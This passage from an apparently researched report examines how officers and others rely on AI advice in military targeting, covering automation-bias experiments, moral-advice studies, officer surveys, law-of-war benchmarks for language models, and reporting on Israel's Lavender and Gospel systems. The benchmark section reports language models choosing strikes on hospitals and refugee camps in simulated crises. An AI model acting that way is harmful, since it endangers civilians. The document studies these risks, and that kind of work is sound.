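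Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests with military participants. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so it is also unclear how much of the deference was specific to machines.

### What explains the difference

The experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause, but it does rule out some simple explanations.

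| | Aircraft (nine countries, West Point) | Filmed scenes (Australia) | Drone and robot (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for checking advice | Visible features in the easier rounds | Person and object on film | Memory of a symbol |
| Time to decide | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | About 20 seconds | No limit |
| Information about the adviser | Tested or still in testing | Warning, then visible mistakes | Warning only |
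| Advice that was right | About half | Half | Half |

Differences in the evidence participants could see fit the pattern best. In the Australian scenes the rifle was on the screen, and in the easier aircraft rounds participants could compare the wings with a guide. In the drone task the symbol had disappeared, and participants could not recover it from the photograph. Results within each study point the same way. Participants followed the robot more when they were unsure, and the aircraft task's harder rounds increased switching by about three percentage points. More of the Australian trainees said that labels affected them once the footage was blurred, although their decisions did not measurably change.

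If this is right, the danger is greatest with outputs that an officer cannot independently check. An officer can compare the label "truck" with the video, but has nothing to look at when the label is "member of armed group X" and was derived from telephone records. The second case is closer to that of the vanished symbol in the drone task.

Time pressure does not explain the conflicting results well. People deferred most in the experiment that let them think for as long as they liked, where extra time did not help because they had nothing left to examine. Zhou and Greipl expected over-reliance to be worst when there is little time to cross-check, and they may still be right. The harder rounds of the aircraft task gave people less time and also hid features, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The Australian trainees, if anything, complained that the scenes were too slow.

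Warnings do not explain the difference between the Australian and American results either, because participants in both experiments were told that the adviser could be wrong. Only the Australians could then catch it making mistakes. Even a single visible mistake may matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were using an AI classifier to screen images for military security risks or to moderate social media. Each saw 14 images, and most groups saw one harmless image that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The timing and seriousness of the error affected how much participants said they trusted the classifier. However, people who say they distrust a tool may still follow it.

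Training probably matters, but these experiments confound it with other differences, such as the type of task. The military participants did tasks with visible evidence, while the people who deferred most were civilians doing a memory test. Research on other subjects gives some support to the idea that expertise protects against over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own work. An obvious next step in separating the effect of training from that of the task is to give Holbrook's memory test to West Point cadets.

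High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical of machines. The drone experiments used pictures of children to raise the stakes, and most people still deferred to the machine. *Black Box Warfare*, a larger military study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), seems to show the opposite. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

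Reluctance to kill could explain both results. In the drone experiments, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. If the Israeli system was recommending strikes, rejecting its advice when many civilians were at risk also meant holding fire. People may accept a machine's advice not to shoot more readily than its advice to shoot, in which case a single measure of trust in AI would not capture the difference. This tendency would also help tools such as Arkin's governor, whose advice is mostly restrictive.

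In the Israeli study, explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. That is an improvement only if the recommendations were right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

### Advisers that are usually right

In the aircraft, Australian and drone experiments, the advice was right only about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate. Researchers include a lot of wrong advice so that they have enough errors to study, but this may lead them to underestimate over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has less reason to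 check the next one than a trainee who has just seen the software mislabel a camera as a rifle.

Testing this would take more participants but no new methods. Half of the participants could see enough evidence to check every answer, and the other half only the label and a summary. If the system is right in 19 of 20 rounds, each person gets wrong advice once, and researchers would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 8% and 18%. The Australian researchers suggest a reliability of 80% for future experiments, which would be an improvement but still well below the accuracy at which people are likely to stop checking the system's answers.

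## Experiments on moral advice from machines

In the target-identification experiments, researchers knew what each aircraft or symbol was, so they could count how often people followed wrong advice. There is no established correct answer to whether 20 civilian deaths are too many for a two-day delay. Researchers can therefore show that people change their minds after receiving moral advice, but it is harder to determine whether they should have.

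### Cadets and an adviser called SIEMA

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to a military setting. In this field study, 62 American cadets, with an average age of 19, worked for three months in a simulated command centre with a "Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant", or SIEMA. SIEMA was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 randomly chosen cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, helped validate targets and analysed threats.

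After a final simulation, each cadet read about a war between unnamed countries and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, a minority of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, a minority of the soldiers | 5 million |
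| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets answered three times, first without advice. SIEMA then recommended in writing minimizing total deaths, which meant option 5, and the cadets answered again. Finally, SIEMA recommended minimizing civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and they answered a third time. Neither recommendation contained new facts, because the options already listed the approximate deaths.

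After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. These were 20 of the 41 advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The median answer went from option 2 to option 3 and back to option 2.

Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people. The percentages for the robot and the human are almost identical, but the groups were small. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 25 points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

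They also report that 14 of the 30 cadets did not return to their original answer, and interpret this as lasting change that integrated the new advice. But only one cadet in the whole study ended more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 had gone past their original answer in the direction of SIEMA's latest advice. Six more cadets, who had not changed their answer after the first recommendation, also moved that way after the second. The cadets gave their final answer straight after that recommendation, so nobody knows how long any of these changes lasted.

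### The reasons they wrote down

The cadets explained their second and third answers in writing, and two researchers sorted the explanations by theme. An explanation could count under several themes.

| Reason | Cadets who gave it after the first advice | After the second advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest total deaths or success of the mission | 29 | 17 |
| Duty to protect civilians | 20 | 35 |
| Soldiers accept the risks of war | 9 | 18 |
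| Trust in SIEMA | 11 | 6 |

One cadet wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death." Another followed the advice only in part, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Several cadets advised by a robot doubted that a computer could understand morality. Those with a human adviser didn't raise that doubt, though one called the adviser an idiot and another could not remember who the adviser was.

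Cadets said in effect that they were just following SIEMA in no more than 8% of their explanations at either stage. Tossell and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets did not obey SIEMA unthinkingly. The evidence is weak, because the cadets' reasons changed along with the advice. More of them mentioned total deaths after SIEMA advised minimising those, and more mentioned civilians after it advised protecting them. The cadets may have been persuaded, or may have followed the advice and then found a reason for it.

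### Why people change their answers

The cadets might have deferred to machines in particular or to any adviser. They might also have been open-minded, or have wanted to please the people running the study. Special deference to machines is the least likely of these explanations, because human advisers had about as much influence as robots.

A larger online experiment is evidence that people defer to advisers in general. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". Half of the versions left out the supporting argument.

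| Source of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but neither its source nor whether it included an argument made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. If so, open-mindedness explains little of the effect, since open-minded people should respond to reasons. However, the main argument for pushing is that saving five lives is better than saving one, and participants could think of that themselves. They would find it harder to come up with an argument about the military value of a bridge.

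The wish to please is harder to rule out. SIEMA was part of the cadets' course, and when the same adviser has just told a cadet to choose the opposite, the cadet may conclude that the exercise is about changing one's mind. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what people say from what they think. They gave 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some participants answered alone. Others joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them. The rest answered after a supposed AI, which gave its answers with or without reasons. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that went against common moral views.

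Participants answered aloud and filled in a private form. Their spoken answers differed from their written ones 56% of the time with the actors, but less than 3% of the time with the AI. Participants therefore often pretended to agree with the actors, but rarely with the AI. However, the researchers read the forms, so participants may still have written what they thought the researchers wanted.

Venerina and colleagues also found that the AI had more influence when it gave reasons, which conflicts with Krügel's result. However, they describe measuring how far answers were from a baseline derived from the group that answered alone, yet they treat a smaller distance as more conformity, when it should mean less. Unless they actually measured the distance from the scripted answers, their ranking of the groups would be reversed.

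A repeat of the cadet study could separate the explanations by adding a few groups and changing the procedure:

- One group would answer three times without advice, since some people change their answer simply because someone asks again.
- Another would read the same recommendations as unsigned notes. If these moved as many people, the adviser's standing would not matter.
- Some cadets would get a sound argument and others a faulty one. Open-minded cadets should respond more to the sound one.
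- Half of the cadets would get the advice to protect civilians first. In the original study everyone got it last, so it is impossible to distinguish following the latest advice from returning to a view they already held.
- Someone unconnected with the course would ask again a few weeks later, when there is less reason to please anyone.

### Tests of language models on the law of war

How much this influence matters depends partly on how good the advice is. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) points out that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. Few independent researchers have run such tests. Four studies do state their method: *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), and *From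 Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025).

| Study | Task | Who or what judged the answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | 519 multiple-choice questions | A key taken from US military texts and checked by people | 81% to 95% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Plans for 136 situations from real wars | Three AI models using lawyers' checklists | 31% to 92% compliance with the law |
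| Drinkall | 90 simulated crises | Fixed labels for each possible action | Attacks on civilian targets in 17% to 67% of runs |
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 plainly unlawful requests | Three AI models | 89% to 100% refused |

The high multiple-choice scores mostly show that models know the rules. In one question from Johns and colleagues, an attack would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualty makes an attack unlawful, and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which is what the commander needs to know. The models did worse on questions that involved weighing competing values or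 applying proportionality under uncertainty.

Tests in other areas of law also suggest that multiple-choice scores overstate models' legal ability. The 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered closed questions well, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing a legal analysis. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and professionals, and found overall scores between 0.34 and 0.58.

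Li and colleagues set a task closer to a commander's problem, because their models had to propose a course of action. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, more than any other kind. Three experts in military law wrote the checklists, including one that compares expected advantage with expected harm. Such a checklist must contain some version of the exchange rate *k*, so a high score means agreement with these three experts about what is excessive. The three AI judges were also among the nine models tested, which may have raised their scores. The finding about small models is probably more robust, because the gap is so large. A model that could run on a laptop complied 31% of the time, and only 7.5% after the researchers compressed it further.

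Drinkall included obviously unlawful actions, such as striking a hospital or a refugee camp, among the options, so no judge was needed. Six simulated governments, all run by the same model, each chose up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions per run. A run counted as a violation if it included even one strike on a civilian target. The models averaged between 0.9 and 3.5 such strikes per run. However, they were playing governments at war and might behave differently when advising a person.

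Rewording the question is a particularly useful test here because it needs no answer key. If a model calls the depot strike lawful when the prompt mentions 20 deaths among 400 residents, and unlawful when the prompt says that 380 of the 400 will survive, at least one verdict is wrong. None of the four studies reports such a test for a debatable attack. Mavi and colleagues found models more vulnerable to complex requests that used technical language or asked for code, but those requests were plainly unlawful. Drinkall changed only the region of the crisis. This made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets, although each model had just ten runs per region. It did affect attacks on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. Gemini 2.5 chose these 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

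Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in these studies and would probably score higher, but a higher score on a lawyers' checklist would not settle cases on which lawyers disagree.

### Measuring over-reliance when experts disagree

For some moral advice, researchers can measure over-reliance against a known right answer. Lawyers would agree that a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp is wrong, so researchers could plant it among sound advice and count how often people follow it (commission errors), as they did with aircraft. For the depot strike, they need a measure that does not depend on knowing the right answer.

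One candidate is the instability of people's judgements. Researchers could randomly advise half of the officers to approve the strike and half to refuse it, without giving either group new facts. The influence of the advice is then

*S* = (share approving after advice to approve) − (share approving after advice to refuse)

*S* is zero if the advice has no effect and 100 points if everyone obeys it. In Krügel's experiment, *S* was 77 − 23 = 54 points when ChatGPT gave advice without an argument. *S* cannot be calculated for the cadet study because every cadet got the same advice in the same order. A large *S* is a warning sign, but it may only mean that the case is close and many people were undecided. A small *S* is not necessarily good, since officers who never listen to anyone would also produce one.

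Another approach is to check whether people have examined the reasons for the advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that people can separate a verdict from the reasons for it. They measured the values of 121 people and offered each three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, participants chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose it more often than an adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision. A study that records only whether people adopt the verdict would miss this distinction.

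A researcher could plant a flaw in the system's reasons for the depot strike. The system might recommend the strike because it gains 48 hours, although another page lists reinforcements as arriving after 24. An officer who approves the strike without noticing the flaw has relied too much on the system, even if other reasons could justify the strike. This test is better than asking officers to explain their decisions afterwards, because their explanations may simply follow the advice, as with the cadets.

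The most informative measure is probably whether people respond to the quality of the argument. Researchers would calculate *S* once for sound arguments and once for faulty ones. If it is 40 points for both, officers are deferring regardless of the argument's quality, but if it is 40 for sound arguments and 10 for faulty ones, they are paying attention to the argument. Experts who disagree about whether the strike is excessive can still agree that an argument is faulty if it is based on a count of two residents instead of 20. Krügel and colleagues tested only part of this, because they compared an argument with no argument, not a good argument with a bad one.

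This measure is also limited because an officer may have good reason to trust a lawyer whose advice has proved sound for years, even when the lawyer gives no argument. The experiment would also have to be much larger than the cadet study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 points to 10, it would need about 90 people in each of four groups, or nearly six times as many as worked with SIEMA.

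## Surveys of officers and cadets

Many senior officers will fill in a questionnaire, but few would spend three months in a simulated command centre, as the cadets advised by SIEMA did. Researchers have used surveys to learn which safeguards these officers value and what problems they expect. The answers are much weaker evidence of what they would do during an attack.

### Rating imaginary technologies

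The most detailed survey of senior officers is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran it in October 2023 among officers studying there and at the Naval War College. It used a conjoint design, in which each respondent rates several imaginary products whose features the researcher combines at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare average ratings to estimate how much each feature affects them.

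Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) reports usable answers from nearly 100 officers and notes that they do not represent the US military as a whole. Each officer read nine scenarios in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The scenarios varied nine features: the technology's platform (ground, air or space), its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilian casualties, the soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other country used the technology. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

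| Change in the scenario | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Same change in steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
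| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

The platform made no significant difference, and neither did another country's use of the technology, even when that country was China or Russia. The answers were fairly consistent: when Lushenko showed officers the same scenario twice, 87% of the ratings agreed.

In a conjoint survey, the size of an effect depends on the range of values the researcher chose. The effect of civilian casualties is therefore not proof that officers care three times as much about casualties as about precision, though it is nearly three times as large. Casualties ranged from almost none to hundreds or more. The precision levels followed an earlier survey of the public, in which "moderate" meant right 85% of the time and "maximum" meant 99%. If the lowest level had been 50%, precision would probably have had a larger effect.

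The officers also knew how many civilians the technology had harmed before they rated it. A commander looking at a recommendation has only a forecast. It is hardly surprising that officers distrust a system after reading that it caused hundreds of casualties, and their answers don't reveal whether they would have spotted the problem beforehand.

The averages seem to show mild trust, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. On the converted scale, where 0.5 is neutral, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology under shared control. Of the averages Lushenko discusses, only the one for the most civilian casualties (0.47) is below neutral. Trust was almost the same under US regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. The officers seem to have wanted some oversight but not to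 have cared much who provided it.

A bigger problem is that Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, while the scenarios describe technology for carrying out strikes, relaying messages, gathering intelligence or protecting troops. He argues that the attitudes carry over because senior officers are responsible for connecting operations to the aims of the war. He also suggests that critics could rewrite the scenarios around decisions such as how to end a war. Until somebody does, the survey is better evidence about weapons and intelligence tools than about software that advises a war cabinet.

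### The exchange rates officers use

The officers could also explain their ratings in their own words, and some comments directly addressed proportionality. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties from a system that saved at least as many American soldiers. In the terms of the fuel depot example, that is an exchange rate of one civilian for one soldier.

The ratings suggest that the group as a whole applied something more like a fixed limit on civilian deaths than a trade-off between deaths and military benefit. Trust fell once civilian deaths exceeded about 20, however much the technology contributed to the mission. If officers had been making a trade-off, they should have tolerated more deaths when the contribution was larger. US forces have used a similar casualty cut-off. Officers who spent years working under such limits may have absorbed them, as Dorsey feared, though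 the survey did not test this.

Another officer wanted precision "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. A buyer could make that a requirement, but would still have to ask what the 95% refers to, as with the software that screened 100,000 people.

### Human oversight at different levels of command

Lushenko varied the level of decision, which the conjoint survey did not, in a separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. He describes it in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). The baseline group of officers read about a military technology that used AI but were not told who controlled it. Each of four other groups read that the technology served either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the war as a whole, and that either a human or a machine oversaw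 it.

Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for those under human oversight, the case closest to a decision-support system. Human oversight therefore seems to have reduced the loss of trust by a little under half. The evidence for the 10.5% is weaker, because that effect was significant in only one of Lushenko's two statistical tests.

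The most surprising result was that the officers supported machine oversight of tactical decisions more than any of the other three uses, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this use "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs and the soldiers carry out its orders. Such use is not decision support, since no person makes the decision, but a headquarters where officers approve every recommendation after a few seconds would work in much the same way.

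### The trust paradox

This gap between support and trust also appears among the public. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) asked 1,008 American adults in October 2022 whether they supported and whether they trusted AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, driverless cars and social media moderation. Support exceeded trust in all five areas. The gap was largest for police surveillance, at 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by armed drones at 0.054.

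"Paradox" is a strong word for a gap this small. The gap of 0.054 is about a fifth of a step on the original five-point scale. It could arise if one person in five marked support one step higher than trust and everyone else marked them the same.

Kreps and colleagues tested five possible reasons for supporting a technology one does not trust: fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, the efficiency of replacing human labour, optimism about future versions, and transparency. All except transparency significantly influenced attitudes. However, this part of the analysis concentrated on software that replaces human moderators on social media, and Kreps and colleagues say it did not study the gap between support and trust itself. It is therefore weak evidence about why an officer would support a targeting tool.

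Supporting a tool without trusting it can be reasonable. A commander may want collateral damage software in the headquarters and still insist on checking every estimate, which is close to what the duty of precautions requires. The combination becomes dangerous when there is no time to check, because an officer with six minutes for each target may follow the system despite doubting it.

Lushenko worries that officers feel obliged to support technologies that their superiors have declared essential. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, he says that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". The survey is consistent with this, but it did not compare officers under such pressure with others. In some cases the pressure is now an explicit order. The University of Amsterdam's *Legaid* project, which studies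 AI legal assistants in armed forces, says that the US military requires its officers to use GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. When officers distrust a tool they must use, their distrust can protect civilians only if it leads them to check the output.

Results also depend on whether a survey asks about trust, support or legitimacy. Lushenko says in the podcast that he surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes and found a gap in the other direction, with chaplains regarding some uses as legitimate but supporting them less. A ministry that wants to report favourable attitudes to AI could probably do so by choosing which of the three to ask about.

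### Cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This willingness should concern their instructors, because lower accuracy in a targeting tool means more attacks on the wrong people.

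Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow followed this with a survey article, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which questions the common assumption that cadets will simply trust AI. Lushenko cites it as evidence that people in the military do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In the podcast, he adds that the research shows cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. Such training would be desirable only if the systems were trustworthy.

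A popular explanation for differences between cadets and their commanders is that young people grew up with computers. Sparrow points out that people who grow up with a technology may learn that the old fears about it were groundless, or may become so used to it that they stop noticing problems their elders were right to fear. A survey that finds more trust among the young cannot determine which has happened. The groups also differ in experience, since many of the senior officers had been in combat and made decisions about drones, while the cadets were still students.

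The findings on education are also inconclusive. More educated officers trusted military AI less in Lushenko's experiment on levels of command, but more educated members of the public trusted AI more in the survey by Kreps and colleagues. Neither survey assigned participants their level of education, so other traits may explain the differences in trust.

### Stated trust and actual conduct

Adam Henschke, the third speaker in the podcast, distinguishes between whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. Lushenko's surveys measure only the first. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and notes that some scholars call this "calibrated trust". But calibration depends on a system's actual accuracy, and the technologies in the survey did not exist. Officers could judge only the stated precision, so it was sensible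 to rate 99% above 85%.

It is also unclear how well the ratings predict behaviour. The university cadets were more trusting than senior officers. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft less often than the public did, and their AI knowledge scores were nearly twice the public's, according to Defense One. These results do not contradict each other, because they involve different cadets and different comparisons, but the first gave no basis for predicting the second.

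Lushenko acknowledges that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He also describes earlier research by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. They studied people who coordinate air strikes with ground forces, and drone operators in particular disputed their findings. Trust may therefore differ between people who operate a system and people who rely on it, and between people in danger and officers answering a survey in a classroom.

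Officers want both high precision and human control, but high precision can weaken human control. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate. A force that gives its officers the precision they want may therefore have to work harder to keep their control from becoming a formality, for instance by planting known errors and checking who catches them.

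### Other armed forces

Studies of British attitudes suggest that these concerns are not only American. Lushenko cites research by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers at a staff college, whose attitudes depended on largely the same factors. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people responsible for introducing AI. It identifies legal accountability, the limits of the technology and the involvement of private companies as problems for battlefield command. Lushenko's survey did not include company involvement, and interviews have an advantage here because respondents in a conjoint survey can only rate the concerns the researcher thought of.

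Some older research concerns weapons more than advice. In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy about the risks and benefits of autonomous weapons and their willingness to deploy alongside them. In a later study at the same academy, labels on a screen had no detectable influence on trainee officers' decisions. Using both methods with the same trainees could show whether those who express the most trust are the ones who follow wrong labels.

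*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024) draws on 2021 interviews with military experts in Estonia. Pekarev notes that the interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that by 2024 people had come to see drones as an integral part of conventional war. Lushenko's results may also be dated, because he surveyed officers less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

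Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* describes a more recent British and American trial. In October 2025, defence scientists worked with medics to explore how AI could be aligned with human decisions about which casualties to treat first, and whether medics would rely on it. Such alignment could make medics more comfortable with a system without making it more accurate. A system that decides as a medic does will probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

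### Lawyers who review targets

Military lawyers have described a form of reliance that predates this software. ISRF's *Almost divine power* (2021), which draws on interviews with lawyers who advise on strikes, says commanders sometimes look to them for something close to permission, or for moral and psychological support. One lawyer described being "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death", and another said his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power". The article adds that the lawyers' training did not always prepare them for this.

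The interviews recorded lawyers' impressions of their own influence and were not about AI, but they suggest that some commanders already treat a lawyer's advice as the final decision. Replacing a software recommendation with a lawyer's would not by itself make a commander think harder about 20 deaths in the apartments beside the depot.

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, told Federal News Network that legal advisers have to assess a large amount of information for each targeting decision. The US Air Force has been looking into whether AI could help them assemble their advice faster. The University of Amsterdam project expects chatbots to give legal assessments of planned operations directly to commanders or operators.

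When software finds the relevant documents, the lawyer still reads them and gives the advice, and can notice that a report on the apartments is missing. If the commander asks a chatbot directly, a lawyer may never see the question. A commander looking for permission can also reword the question until the answer is yes, which is harder to do with a lawyer who remembers the previous version.

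## Accounts of systems used in Gaza and Iran

The officers in Lushenko's surveys rated hypothetical technologies, but Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran have used real systems while attacking tens of thousands of targets. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from officials, who have reasons to make them sound careful and effective, and from anonymous insiders, whose claims outsiders can rarely check.

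### Lavender and the Gospel

Two Israeli systems have attracted the most attention. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use, while Lavender deals with people. The best-known claims about Lavender come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

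According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Fortune (2024) adds that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the results were errors but let them adopt the lists without checking why each person was listed. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men so that the air force could bomb them after they went home to their families.

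At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Even a perfectly alert officer would have approved most of them, because confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is a civilian.

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says it is completely false that these tools choose targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. Its account, as updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel as software that directs an analyst's attention to certain objects, and Lavender as a database that connects intelligence about militants. The IDF's rules require an analyst to examine the evidence independently and an authorised officer to approve the target. A commander then weighs the civilian harm expected from that particular strike and decides whether to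 carry it out. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is a militant.

The IDF and Abraham's sources partly agree. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, and in both accounts a person approves each strike. They mainly disagree about how much that person checked, but the IDF describes its rules while Abraham's sources describe what they did. Both accounts could be true, because officers could approve names in 20 seconds even if the rules required independent checks.

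### What later reporting added

The New York Times published stronger evidence at the end of 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous, and on dozens of military records.

The investigation supports parts of both accounts. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, in which Israel had long kept suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Their description is closer to the IDF's than to that of a machine that scores a whole population. But three officers said that in some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. In other units, officers waited until they overheard the person talking about a role in Hamas's military wing.

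The documents are most informative about civilian deaths. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians, and the limit on civilian deaths per strike rarely reached ten.

| Claim | Who or what supports it | The Israeli military's position |
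|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Anonymous officers (Abraham) | Lavender is not a list of people whom forces may attack |
| About 10% of results were errors | Anonymous officers (Abraham) | Gives no error rate |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer (Abraham) | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Some units treated a listing as confirmation | Three anonymous officers (Kingsley) | This was not policy, and superiors would have overruled it |
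| Officers could risk 20 civilian deaths per strike | A military order that reporters verified with officers (Kingsley) | The rules changed but remained lawful |

A statistical model much simpler than Lavender probably mattered as much. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used it to estimate how many civilians were in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

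Suppose 60 people lived in a building before the war, and phone use in its sector has fallen by 75%. The model estimates that 15 people remain, which is under the limit of 20. If half of the missing phones have only run out of power, a better estimate is 37 or 38, which is over the limit. These numbers are invented, but power cuts were common. The model also did not account for the fact that people tend to gather in large groups during a war. Two senior American military officials said that US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy.

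### Individual over-reliance and orders to rely

Early coverage of Lavender focused on hurried officers, but later reporting puts more weight on what commanders asked for. According to Kingsley, the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were then encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Commanders had also widened the definition of a target to include lookouts and money changers.

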